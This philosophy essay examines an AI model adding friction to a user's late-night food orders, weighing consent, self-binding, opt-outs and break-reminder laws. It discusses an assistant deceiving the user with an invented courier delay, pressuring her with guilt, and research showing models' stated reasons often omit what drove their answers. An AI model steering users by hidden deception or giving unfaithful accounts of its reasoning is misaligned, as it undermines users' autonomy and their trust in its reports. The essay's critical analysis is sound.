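Anthropic's summary of the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says the model should speak frankly and treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". This clearly rejects paternalism, and it counts against making Dana explain why she is hungry. The constitution prohibits influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and it allows appeals to emotion only where they are accurate and relevant. It also says that something has probably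 gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

This warning is close to the publicity test, except that the model applies it to its own conduct during a conversation. It would apply to the disguised delay. It might not apply to the pleading, which hides nothing, but the rule about emotion should, because Dana's guilt would be out of proportion to a late meal.

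Publishing such rules is another form of type transparency. Dana could read all the rules and still not know whether tonight's list followed them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to the constitution. At OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. Such tests are valuable to the public because they can show how often a model breaks a rule, but Dana still needs the assistant to tell her what it is doing with her own order.

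### Openness is not enough

The pleading is the clearest evidence that an assistant can be fully open and still treat someone badly. Dana can see how and why the assistant is obstructing her order. If it added, "I'm going to keep asking because I think you'll regret this," the pressure would be just as great. Knowing about the pressure doesn't get her the food, though it does help her to complain or choose another assistant.

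Conversely, De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a person may be able to resist a nudge that is not transparent. If Dana already knows which restaurant she wants, she will scroll straight to it and never suspect that the assistant put the recipe first to steer her. The redirect then does her no harm, but she might still object if she found out. People can object to secrecy because it shows how someone regards them, even when it doesn't change what they do.

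### Asking to be steered unawares

Suppose Dana tells her assistant, "Make it a bit harder for me to order late, and don't tell me when you're doing it." This request is sensible if Bovens is right that even the tricks people play on themselves work best when they can forget about them. Bovens has little objection when someone chooses a partner who nudges her and arranges the fridge so that she eats better. But he adds that taking the carrots because they are at the front is not an autonomous action, even if she autonomously chose that arrangement.

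If the assistant then uses the silent redirect, a notice beside the recipe would defeat the purpose of Dana's request, so the assistant doesn't always need to disclose each instance. But unlike before, Dana knows that there will be friction, roughly what kind, and what it is for. Without that general knowledge, she would have nothing to agree to. She has given up only the right to be told when it happens.

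Hansen and Jespersen might still object if the redirect affects what Dana deliberates about. They want people to consent to each hidden nudge of that kind, and Dana can't do that without spoiling the effect. That requirement seems too strict for a choice between noodles and an omelette. They worried that people take responsibility for decisions that others have secretly shaped, but this worry is much weaker when Dana asked for the shaping herself.

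She should keep one protection, a truthful answer whenever she asks whether the assistant is steering her. Without it, she could not check what the assistant was doing in her name or discover that it had gone beyond what she asked for. Whether an agreement made on Sunday still counts at 11 pm is a separate question.

The same request could even cover the disguised delay, if Dana told the assistant it could invent an excuse. The lie would wrong her less because she had authorised it, but she would still be unable to trust a real message about couriers. The assistant could avoid that problem by giving no reason for the wait.

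### When the explanation is wrong

A truthful answer is hard to guarantee, because a language model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. When Dana asks why the recipe came first, the model generates an explanation that may not match the process that produced the list. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions arranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

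Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time on average. Later models may do better, but a fluent explanation can still be false.

Dana's assistant could therefore say "I put the recipe first because you wanted to cook more" without intending to deceive, when it had learned in training that users give higher ratings after seeing recipes. Where the friction comes from a fixed rule, as with the open delay, the provider can show the rule itself, along with who set it and when, instead of relying on the model's account. A ranking learned in training has no such rule, and the provider may not know why the recipe came first. The provider could then honestly label the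 list as ordered by the assistant, without claiming to know why.

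## Prior consent: friction the user asked for

Someone who asked for friction beforehand seems to have little reason to complain when it arrives. If Dana had told her assistant on Sunday to hold any late order for ten minutes, the open delay would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because she would have consented to it. But she actually said something vaguer. A designer who claims a user's consent has to show what kind of agreement the user gave, and some kinds do very little to justify the friction.

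### Grades of agreement

Agreement is stronger the clearer it is that a person knew what she was agreeing to, and that she was talking about the friction itself and not only the problem it might solve. From weakest to strongest, Dana might have given any of these:

| Form of agreement | What Dana did or said | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Accepted terms that mention "features to support healthy habits" | Nothing that would not be acceptable anyway |
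| Passing complaint | "I eat such rubbish at night" | Asking whether she would like help |
| Stated goal | "I want to stop ordering takeaway late at night" | The reminder, and an offer of something stronger |
| Specific instruction | "If I order after ten, hold it for ten minutes" | The open delay, until she withdraws the instruction |
| Instruction to ignore later objections | "And don't let me skip the wait, whatever I say" | Disputed |

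Hardly anyone reads terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent missed the clause. Users would be just as likely to miss a line about healthy habits, so we could not infer what Dana wants from her acceptance of it.

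People make passing complaints about themselves to be sociable, or in the hope that someone will disagree. A friend soon forgets such a remark, but an assistant with a memory may store it as a preference and act on it a month later, when the user has no idea which remark prompted it.

### A goal is not yet permission

Dana's "I want to stop this" is more serious than a complaint, but she is describing what she wants to happen without saying what the assistant should do.

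A person can share a goal and reject a means to it. Dana could stop ordering food late by eating a proper dinner, keeping soup in the freezer or deleting the restaurant's app. Telling her flatmate that she wanted to drink less would not give him permission to pour her wine down the sink, and she could be furious if he did without contradicting herself. Her goal also leaves room for exceptions, since most people who resolve to stop doing something ordinary don't mean they will never do it again.

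Consent can be implied when both people know what is being agreed to. A patient who rolls up her sleeve in front of a nurse with a syringe agrees to an injection without saying a word. A designer could not defend the delay this way, because nobody had proposed one when Dana mentioned takeaway.

She did choose to tell the assistant, though, perhaps because she wanted recipes or encouragement, or just to think aloud. That is enough to justify the reminder, which only repeats what she said. It also gives the assistant a good opportunity to ask, "Would you like me to do anything when you order late?" She can answer in a few seconds, and if the assistant asks when she first mentions the goal, she won't be hungry and waiting for food. Because asking is so easy, an assistant that starts delaying her orders without asking can't claim that it had to guess what she wanted.

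### Self-binding

If Dana says yes, she may want something stronger than a delay she can skip with one press. The usual model for this is the story of Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he blocked his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. He told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. When he begged, they tied him tighter, and he survived hearing the song.

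The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in how ordinary people guard against their own later choices. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) describes a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing to their addiction and leave it with the staff. If a random test found the drug, the clinic would post the letter. A doctor might address his to the state board that could take away his licence. Schelling thought of such people as being in a contest with themselves, taking precautions while sober against wanting the drug later. Putting an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom is a milder example.

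In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defines binding oneself more exactly, as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. He adds that the first decision must set something going in the outside world, so resolve alone does not count. By this standard, Dana did not bind herself when she resolved to stop. Mentioning her decision to her assistant did not bind her either, unless she mentioned it so that the assistant would act.

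In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster sorts the devices people use to bind themselves. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, reward themselves for avoiding it, make themselves wait, or arrange to remain ignorant of something. An assistant can provide nearly all of these. Both the open delay and the disguised delay make the user wait, and the disguised delay also relies on the user's ignorance.

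### When she takes it back

Suppose Dana gives the strongest instruction in the table on Sunday. At 11 pm on Wednesday, she tells the assistant that she remembers the instruction but has changed her mind and wants the food now. She is sober and knows what she is giving up. It is not obvious why Sunday's instruction should still count.

People who think Dana's earlier request should count can argue that binding oneself is one way a person runs her own life. If the assistant releases Dana as soon as she asks, she can never use it as Ulysses used his crew, and it has disregarded a decision she made carefully on Sunday. She also foresaw that she would object. Ulysses's crew learned nothing new when he begged, because he had told them he would, and Dana's "whatever I say" covers what she is saying now. Society also often holds people to decisions they have come to regret. Someone who signs a lease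 can't cancel it merely because she no longer likes the flat.

The lease differs because a landlord has relied on it, whereas Dana's instruction involves only her. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", since whoever can impose such an obligation can also lift it. If Dana's instruction on Sunday had authority because it was hers, her withdrawal of it on Wednesday has the same authority. She also foresaw that she would object but couldn't foresee the reason, which was that she had spent Wednesday evening in a hospital waiting room with her mother and got home without having eaten.

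Psychiatrists face a much more serious version of this problem. A person with bipolar disorder may, while well, sign a directive that asks doctors to treat her in her next episode even if she refuses. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser opposed enforcing such directives in *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982), partly because they could let doctors confine people who object and do not meet the ordinary legal standard for confinement. But when Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported that diagnosis, in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 82 per cent were in favour. Most of these supporters said that illness distorts their thinking and decisions.

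That reason hardly applies to Dana. A craving may affect her judgement, but it doesn't remove her capacity to decide about supper. If she were very drunk, her Sunday instruction would deserve more weight, and the argument for following it would be a small-scale version of the psychiatric one.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which nobody has lost the capacity to decide. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will grow more conservative, so he signs a document that gives the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks his wife might plausibly feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it.

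The case suggests that other people are sometimes still bound by a person's earlier wish after that person has changed. But the young man regards his ideals as essential to who he is, and few people feel that way about a rule against late-night noodles. The peasants also have a great deal at stake.

Philosophers also disagree about which of a person's conflicting wishes should count as what she really wants. Harry Frankfurt argues influentially in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that it matters which desire she wants to be moved by, and this often favours her resolution. Nomy Arpaly replies in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) that people sometimes act more sensibly when they ignore their considered judgement, since that judgement can be mistaken. Schelling discusses a pregnant woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during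 labour whatever she says then, but offers no general rule for deciding which request to respect.

The assistant can decide Dana's case by comparing the possible errors, without resolving this disagreement. If it wrongly lets her withdraw the instruction, she has a meal she regrets and can reinstate the instruction in the morning. If it wrongly holds her to the instruction, software has overruled a competent adult about what she eats. The second error seems worse, so the assistant should accept her withdrawal, or at most delay it briefly. Dana then can't rely on the assistant to hold her to her earlier decision, but she can still leave her bank card with her flatmate, who knows her and can see what state she is in.

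### Self-nudging through an assistant

Most people who want help with a habit want something milder than physical restraint. Reijula and Hertwig (2022), in *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect*, propose that people learn the techniques behind nudges and use them on themselves. They can set reminders, describe a choice to themselves differently, make temptations harder to reach (by moving the biscuits to the top shelf, for example), or tell others about their commitments so that they feel accountable. Reijula and Hertwig argue that this avoids the usual worries about paternalism and manipulation because the same person arranges the choice and makes it.

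The argument works well for the biscuits but less well if Dana asks an assistant to do the arranging, because the assistant then makes some of the decisions. "If I order after ten, hold it for ten minutes" leaves it almost nothing to decide, so the open delay would be close to a self-nudge. "Do whatever it takes to stop me" lets it choose the method, the moment and the words. Dana would have approved the aim but none of the assistant's particular actions, which is not much better than having only told it her goal.

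Even a precise request leaves open whether consent stops an otherwise manipulative method from being manipulation or only removes the user's grounds for complaint. Consent can have either effect. A surgeon who cuts a consenting patient does not commit assault. A magician still deceives an audience that has agreed to be deceived, but they have no grounds to complain.

The disguised delay is like the magician's trick. Suppose Dana says on Sunday, "Hold my late orders and tell me you're looking for couriers." If she has forgotten this by Wednesday, the message deceives her just as it would have without her consent. It is still manipulation on accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence or as inducing mistakes. But her request excuses it. Irving had a weaker defence when he manipulated Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, because Tonya had not asked him to.

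Dana's prior consent doesn't fully excuse the disguised delay, because she can't withdraw it while the delay is working if she doesn't know that it is happening. With the open delay, she can see what the assistant is doing and change her mind on the night. She may have meant to give an ordinary instruction that she could cancel at any time, but nothing about a disguised delay would prompt her to cancel it. An assistant that received this request should explain the problem before agreeing, and should suggest the open delay instead.

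Pleading is different. Suppose Dana says, "Don't take my first yes. Tell me I'm letting myself down." People ask much the same of running partners and personal trainers. The repeated appeals still put pressure on her, so on the pressure account her consent doesn't change what the assistant is doing. But the assistant is no longer presuming to judge her, because she wrote the reproach herself, and she can recognise it as her own on the night. Her consent removes most of what was objectionable, and little seems left to excuse.

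Dana has told the assistant to disregard a yes, so it needs another way to tell when she means it. She withdraws the instruction by saying "Stop asking me", not merely by saying yes to the food. She and the assistant could also agree on a phrase that ends the pleading, which the assistant would have to obey the first time she used it. Guilt can still do harm when the user has consented to it. Someone with an eating disorder might ask to be reproached every night because she is ill, and a provider would have good reason to decline.

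### How many people accept a commitment

A provider might want to add friction without being asked, on the assumption that people with a goal would agree to it if consulted. Economists have tested a similar assumption by offering people ways to restrict themselves and counting how many accept.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen current and former customers a savings account that locked their money away until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen themselves. Customers could withdraw early only in an emergency, such as an illness or a death in the family. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 people (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone who got the offer, including those who refused it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

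Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract with Filipino smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. A smoker who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. She got the money back if she passed; otherwise it went to charity. Eleven per cent of those offered the contract accepted. Smokers offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and an effect remained in surprise tests at twelve months.

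In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested a much gentler tool with American Android users, an app feature that let them set daily time limits on other apps and adjust those limits for later days. Nearly four in five people with the feature used it to restrict themselves. On average, people with the feature spent 22 minutes less a day on social media, video and web browsing over twelve weeks, a fall of about 16 per cent.

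Take-up was therefore lowest where people could lose money and highest where they could easily change their minds. The trials also differed in who took part. The phone users had already volunteered for a study of phone use and installed an app for it, so they were probably more interested in restricting themselves than most people. The smokers had not all decided to quit, and some of the bank's customers may have had no money to spare.

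Even so, the results are a strong reason not to presume consent. A bank that had locked up all 710 customers' savings, assuming they would approve, would have been wrong about roughly seven in ten of them. It would also have gained little, because the voluntary offer alone raised average savings a great deal. Take-up of a ten-minute delay on takeaway orders might be closer to that of the phone limits than to that of the smoking contract, but nobody knows, and a provider can find out by asking its users.

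People who refuse friction may sometimes be the ones who need it most, since Allcott and colleagues found that people underestimated their own problems with self-control. This supports paternalism, which here means helping people who have not consented, but it can't show that they did consent.

People can also accept an arrangement that is bad for them. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes another Filipino savings scheme, in which customers promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose, but 55 per cent of those who signed up broke the agreement and lost money. They had consented but misjudged what they would be able to do, which is a further reason to let people withdraw.

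### Break reminders in Claude and Copilot

Two features of AI assistants show the difference between friction that a user has set up and friction the user didn't ask for. On 9 July 2026, Anthropic released Reflect, a dashboard that shows people how they have been using Claude. Users can also set quiet hours or schedule a suggestion to take a break, according to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). Anthropic calls both "reminders of your own preferences".

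According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, a user chooses how much daily time with Claude triggers a break reminder. When it appears, she can stop, snooze it or dismiss it. She also picks the days and times for quiet hours. If she opens Claude during them, a message tells her that she set this time aside, and she can press "Continue" or come back later. Anthropic describes this as "light friction" and says that neither feature is a hard lock. Engadget's *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard* adds that the reminders can come as often as every 15 minutes and that quiet hours can differ from day to day.

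Early accounts of Reflect disagreed about whether Claude itself decides that someone is using it too much. The Czech site Letem světem Applem reported that Claude could recognise unusually intensive use, or growing reliance, and suggest a pause. The Next Web's headline, *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*, gives a similar impression, although the article describes reminders that users schedule. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) calls the quiet hours and break reminders optional.

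Anthropic's own pages support Axios's account. They describe a reminder that appears when a user reaches the time limit she set, and they do not mention detecting heavy use. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on the dashboard. Claude must now keep some count of time to deliver the reminders, but counting minutes towards a limit the user chose is different from judging that she has spent too long.

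The Czech report may have confused the reminders with another part of Reflect, a monthly recap of a person's topics and habits. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the recap is available by default to eligible users who have Claude's memory switched on, though Claude creates it only when someone opens the page. The recap interprets how people use Claude, but it doesn't interrupt them, and it works independently of the break reminders.

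Someone who sets quiet hours has therefore given a specific instruction, the fourth grade in the table. She chose both the goal and the interruption, and she can override the instruction with the "Continue" button. One weakness is that the setting stays on until she changes it. If she blocked out her evenings during a busy spring and never returned to the menu, the message she sees in October is based on a preference she may no longer have. An assistant could address this by asking every few months whether she still wants the setting.

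Microsoft's Copilot appears to have shown a break reminder to a user who had not set one. In February 2026, a reporter for Windows Latest wrote that he had been using the free web version for several hours of casual research when a message appeared at the top of the chat, beginning "Time for a break? Copilot is an AI, but you're not." He could dismiss it with a button. He had not seen anyone else report the message and had no explanation from Microsoft, so he could only guess what triggered it. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT users would also start to see gentle reminders during long sessions.

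The Copilot message resembles Dana's reminder, except that she had stated a goal and the Copilot user hadn't. It required one click, and he rather liked it. But he first thought it was meant to slow him down because he was near a usage limit, and even after ruling that out, he thought Microsoft might have a hidden agenda. Someone who sets her own quiet hours doesn't need to wonder why a message appears. He had sent a prompt only every 10 or 15 minutes while doing other things, so if the length of the session triggered the message, Copilot may have counted an open tab as hours of absorbed use.

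An unrequested message has the advantage of reaching people who never open a settings menu. The commitment trials suggest there will be many of them, and some would be glad of a prompt. A company could reach the same people and still get their agreement if the assistant asked, in its first message after a long session, "Would you like a reminder like this in future?" and then followed the answer.

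### When a legislature decides

The law requires some break reminders, whatever the user or the company would prefer. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company that offers a companion chatbot to remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours during continuing interactions, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship with her, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

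The legislature's decision replaces the user's consent here. Adults already decide many things for children, because children are still developing the judgement that gives consent its authority. There is also little reason to wait for the companies to act, since De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps that try to keep people from leaving.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) points out that the law does not define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a teenager who goes to the bathroom for a few minutes restarts the three-hour count toward a break reminder. Oregon has adopted the same reminder for minors, effective January 2027. From the same date, Washington will require chatbots to tell minors every hour that they are talking to an AI, but will not require them to suggest a break.

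A Chinese rule that may extend to adults took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), these services must remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a narrower duty, which applies when someone shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction.

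Under the first reading, everyone gets the same message after the same amount of time, without anyone assessing them individually. Under the second, the provider has to watch how an adult behaves and decide whether she is dependent, so the message implies a judgement that she may reasonably resent. This narrower rule interrupts fewer people but is more intrusive for those it does interrupt.

Neither version rests on an adult's consent, because she may have opposed the law, and living under it is not the same as agreeing to it. A lawmaker has to defend such a reminder as mild paternalism that may help some people and takes a moment of everyone else's time. That defence is respectable for a message that anyone can dismiss, but it would be much weaker for a compulsory ten-minute wait.

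California's legislature has since gone further for children. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed a version of a new bill in July. That version would limit a child by default to one hour in a single conversation with a companion chatbot and two hours a day in total, and only a parent could change these settings. According to California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, lawmakers passed the bill and sent it to the governor. Such a limit restrains a child much as a self-imposed one would, but the child did not ask for it and a parent controls it. An adult's consent could justify this kind of limit only if she had chosen to give someone else control of the settings.

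## Ease of opting out

Under the Californian bill, only a parent could lift a child's time limit. Adults can usually get past the friction an assistant adds, and designers often defend it on that ground. The strength of that defence depends on how easy it is to opt out. A nudge has to be easy and cheap to avoid, but Thaler and Sunstein admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". The philosopher Gabriel De Marco complains more broadly that people often appeal to how easy a nudge is to resist but rarely explain what that means.

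### Noticing pressure and resisting it

One explanation comes from Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. He thinks an influence can leave every option open and still control someone. To count as a nudge, it must also be easy to resist, which means that a person who doesn't want to do what it pushes her towards can oppose the pressure without effort. She can do this if:

1. she has the capacity to become aware of the pressure;
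2. she has the capacity to inhibit the tendency it triggers in her; and
3. neither the influence nor her circumstances significantly undermine her use of those capacities.

Saghai calls an influence that keeps the options open but fails this test a "behavioural prod". In his main example, an investigator falsely suggests to people that they loved asparagus as children, and they then want it more. They can still refuse asparagus, but they don't know there is an influence to resist. The disguised delay fails for a similar reason. Saghai points out that people find it harder to reject a false belief when they expect its source to be truthful, and Dana expects a message about couriers to be truthful.

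The pleading meets the first condition but fails the third because each new reproach adds to the stress that makes her likely to give in.

The silent redirect is harder to judge. De Marco and Douglas reject the first condition with the example of Liliana, whom Giovanni nudges towards a chocolate pudding so secretly that she could not easily find out. She feels tempted, reflects that one exception to her diet will make the next one easier, and takes the salad. She seems to have resisted the nudge easily without knowing about it. But Liliana noticed that she was tempted. A quick recipe at the top of a list may not feel like a temptation, so the redirect is harder to resist on a night when Dana only wants something hot.

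### One tap at 11 pm

Saghai calls the third condition the key one in practice. Fatigue, stress, anxiety, time pressure and distraction all weaken people's ability to notice and resist pressure. Dana is tired and hungry. Her hunger probably helps her resist the friction, since it draws her towards the food, but her tiredness makes it harder to do anything that takes thought, such as typing an answer or finding a skip button in the corner of the screen.

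Pressing the button on the open delay takes a second but can still be hard. In a reply to his critics, Saghai (2013) redescribes the two capacities as recognising a conflict between goals and resolving it. If Dana resolved that conflict on the bus home, she only has to tap the button. If she hasn't, she sees her resolution on the screen, and pressing the button means deciding on the spot that tonight is an exception or admitting that she is giving in. She may sit through the ten minutes to avoid doing either. The wording also affects the difficulty, since a button labelled "Skip and break my promise" is much harder to press than one labelled "Skip the wait", though both take the same tap.

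The number of seconds it takes to opt out is therefore a poor measure of how easy opting out is. A provider could instead look at nights when Dana later said she was glad of the meal. If she often waited the full ten minutes on those nights, the button was probably hard to press, unless she didn't mind waiting.

This weakens the defense of late-night friction on the grounds that Dana is too tired to choose well. If she is too tired to weigh a meal against her resolution, she may also be too tired to notice pressure and resist it. Saghai's third condition excludes steering people who are already under mental strain, and a strict reading would rule out nearly all friction at 11 pm. That reading is too strict for the reminder, because saying yes takes no more thought than placing the order did. A reasonable standard is that getting past the friction should never take more effort than making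 the request.

For policies that affect many people, Saghai judges ease of resistance by what an average person could manage. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a response to his article, argues that we must ask whether the influence is easy to resist from the affected person's own perspective. A government can rarely do this, but an assistant deals with one person. If Dana is dyslexic, typing an answer is a real burden for her, even if it is easy for the average user.

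### Three exits, and leaving altogether

Dana might want to skip the friction once, switch it off for one habit, or switch it off for good. The phone app that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested in *Digital Addiction* offered versions of all three. Most users who reached a daily limit could ask for extra time. They could also change the limit on a single app, or opt out of limits permanently, which about 4 per cent did.

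Dana needs all three because she can change her mind in different ways. She may want noodles tonight and still mean to keep her resolution. She may have dropped this resolution but like the assistant's reminders about going to bed. She may also have decided that she doesn't want software commenting on her habits. If she can only skip, she has to repeat every night that she has dropped the resolution. If she can only switch everything off, she has to give up the bedtime reminders to stop the remarks about takeaway. People who can't find a suitable way to opt out tend to devise a workaround, as one of Chen and Gero's participants did by padding short prompts with repeated letters.

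Dana can also use another service, which tonight might be the restaurant's own app. But switching gets harder as one assistant takes over more of her life. If it handles her orders, messages and payments, going elsewhere at 11 pm means finding her bank card, creating an account and typing in her address. Leaving for good means rebuilding arrangements that may have taken years. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational agents should put their users' interests first, as a professional adviser must. It says we can't reasonably treat an agent like most other tools if it builds a relationship with its user, offers guidance on potentially every part of her life and adapts to her psychology. A provider that tells an annoyed user she is free to leave is relying on an option that its own product has made difficult. The more an assistant does for Dana, the easier it should be for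 her to switch off the friction without leaving.

### The asymmetric paternalism test

Even with a good exit, friction costs something to people who never needed it. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, propose a way to take them into account. A policy is asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who would otherwise make a mistake and costs everyone else little or nothing. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, explains the problem this addresses. A rule requiring airbags has to apply to all new cars or none, so it also binds buyers who would have been better off spending the money on a trip. In its simplest form, the test is whether

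p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of people who would err, B is the average benefit to each of them, and C is the average cost to each of the others.

For an assistant whose only user is Dana, p can be the proportion of late orders that she would regret. Korobkin's difficulty then arises between her nights instead of between people. The assistant can't tell on which nights she would regret ordering, so it has to delay her late orders every night.

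The following numbers are invented. Dana places 120 late orders and would regret 30 of them, so p is 0.25. She would wait up to an hour to avoid a meal she would regret. The delay has no skip button, so she waits every night, even when she ends up not ordering. A delay of t minutes prevents t ÷ (t + 5) of the regretted orders, so five minutes prevents half and ten minutes prevents two-thirds.

| Delay | Regretted orders prevented | Net gain on the 30 nights of regret | Loss on the other 90 nights | Balance |
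|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 270 minutes | 90 minutes | +180 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 750 minutes | 450 minutes | +300 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 900 minutes | 900 minutes | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 840 minutes | 1,800 minutes | −960 |

Any delay shorter than ten minutes passes the test. Dana breaks even at ten minutes, so the longest delay that passes would give her almost no benefit. On these figures, the best delay is a little under four minutes.

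With these assumptions, the longest delay that would pass the test is 60p − 5 minutes, where p is the proportion of late orders Dana would regret. The limit would be 25 minutes if she would regret half of them and one minute if she would regret one in ten. If she would regret fewer than one in twelve, no delay would pass. The proportion may also fall because the friction works, so a delay that passed in January may fail by March.

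A skip button changes the result. Suppose she presses it immediately on 90 per cent of the nights when she would be glad of the meal, but on only half of the nights when she would regret it. A ten-minute delay then prevents 10 regretted orders instead of 20, but the loss on the nights when she would be glad of the meal falls from 900 minutes to 90. The balance rises from zero to 360 minutes, and the longest delay that would pass is just over half an hour. The limit rises only because she skips the delay more often on nights when she would be glad of the meal. If she skipped it equally often on both kinds of night, the limit would still be ten minutes.

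Friction may not be selective in this helpful way. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, reminding people what else they could do with their money can make thrifty people even more cautious without affecting those who overspend. Dana's reminder might similarly put her off a planned treat on an evening when she is already being conscientious, and do nothing when she has a craving.

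Asymmetric paternalism requires more than a positive balance, because the burden on people who make no mistake should also be small in itself. If Dana regretted half her orders, the benefits of a ten-minute delay with no button to skip it would easily outweigh the burden, but she would still have to wait ten minutes every night she was right to order.

### The person who knew what she wanted

Suppose that on Friday Dana has thought about dinner all the way home and wants noodles, but the assistant delays her order and gives her no button to skip the wait. Telling her that the delays do her more good than harm over 120 orders would not answer her objection, since she knew what she wanted that night and the assistant made her wait because of other nights.

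The complaint is more serious when the delay benefits someone else, as when a night-shift worker waits so that a stranger won't regret ordering a curry. It is milder when the person who waits also benefits. Dana loses ten minutes on Friday but avoids a bad meal on Monday, and people often accept small losses for larger gains, as when they buy insurance. But they usually make that choice themselves. Even if the calculation shows that the delay is worthwhile for Dana, it doesn't show that the assistant was entitled to make the choice for her.

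Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudgers believe people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, since they may know best how to live their own lives. An easy exit lets Dana act on those reasons without explaining them. It also removes nearly all of Friday's complaint, because she loses a second instead of ten minutes. It therefore seems better to require an easy exit from friction she didn't ask for before doing the calculation. Otherwise, a large enough benefit on other nights could justify leaving the exit out.

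### When the exit is too easy

Dana can use the same exit when she has a craving. Stricter self-control tools tend to reduce screen time more, and *SwitchTube* (2026) reports that users expect them to. The paper gives the "Ignore Limit" button in Apple's Screen Time as an example of an exit that might be too easy.

Saghai discusses the opposite case, in which a patient deposits money with her doctor and gets it back in instalments as she meets agreed health goals. She chooses this arrangement because it is hard to resist, so on his account it is not a nudge. This is no criticism of the deposit, but anyone defending it has to appeal to the patient's agreement, since she can't easily get out. Similarly, friction from Dana's assistant may not help her if it disappears whenever she asks. If she can't remove it, it is no longer a nudge, and the assistant would need her specific request to use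 it.

People may regret a commitment they can't relax and abandon the tool, but one they can relax too easily hardly constrains them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call this the "commitment-flexibility tradeoff" in their policy brief *Digital addiction*. In their phone experiment, they randomly assigned people to be able to extend a limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. The reasoning behind the waits is that people are less tempted when deciding about a few minutes from now than about the present moment. The researchers are still comparing the groups, and they regard the right amount of friction as an open question.

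Making users wait before an opt-out takes effect may suit Instagram better than food, because an urge to scroll can pass in two minutes, whereas Dana may be hungrier at 11.10 than she was at 11. The wait also makes little sense for the open delay, because a skip button that took two minutes to work would turn that delay into a two-minute one with no exit.

Delaying the switch-off is more promising. In the phone experiment, changes to a limit took effect the next day. Suppose Dana asks for the open delay and agrees that if she switches it off, the change will take effect at noon the next day, though she can still skip the wait at any time. Midnight would be a bad choice, since she could switch the delay off at 11 p.m. and order an hour later. On Tuesday she has a craving. Switching the delay off won't bring the food any sooner, so the craving gives her no reason to do it. She may skip the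 wait, but the delay will still be there on Wednesday. On Thursday she decides to give up the resolution. She switches the delay off and, with one extra tap, skips the wait for the last time. The delay ends at noon on Friday.

This compromise separates a decision about tonight from a decision about every night. It depends on the skip button, because without one Dana would have to sit through ten minutes on Thursday under an arrangement she had just ended. It does not suit the pleading, since it would be hard to defend an assistant that reproached her for one more evening after she had told it to stop. Dana must also have agreed to the delayed switch-off in advance. If the assistant added the friction on its own initiative, it has no right to continue after she objects.

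Switching everything off for good should always work immediately, because Dana may need it when the assistant has misunderstood her or is malfunctioning. She could misuse it to skip the delay on a bad night, but losing all her other settings should make her hesitate.

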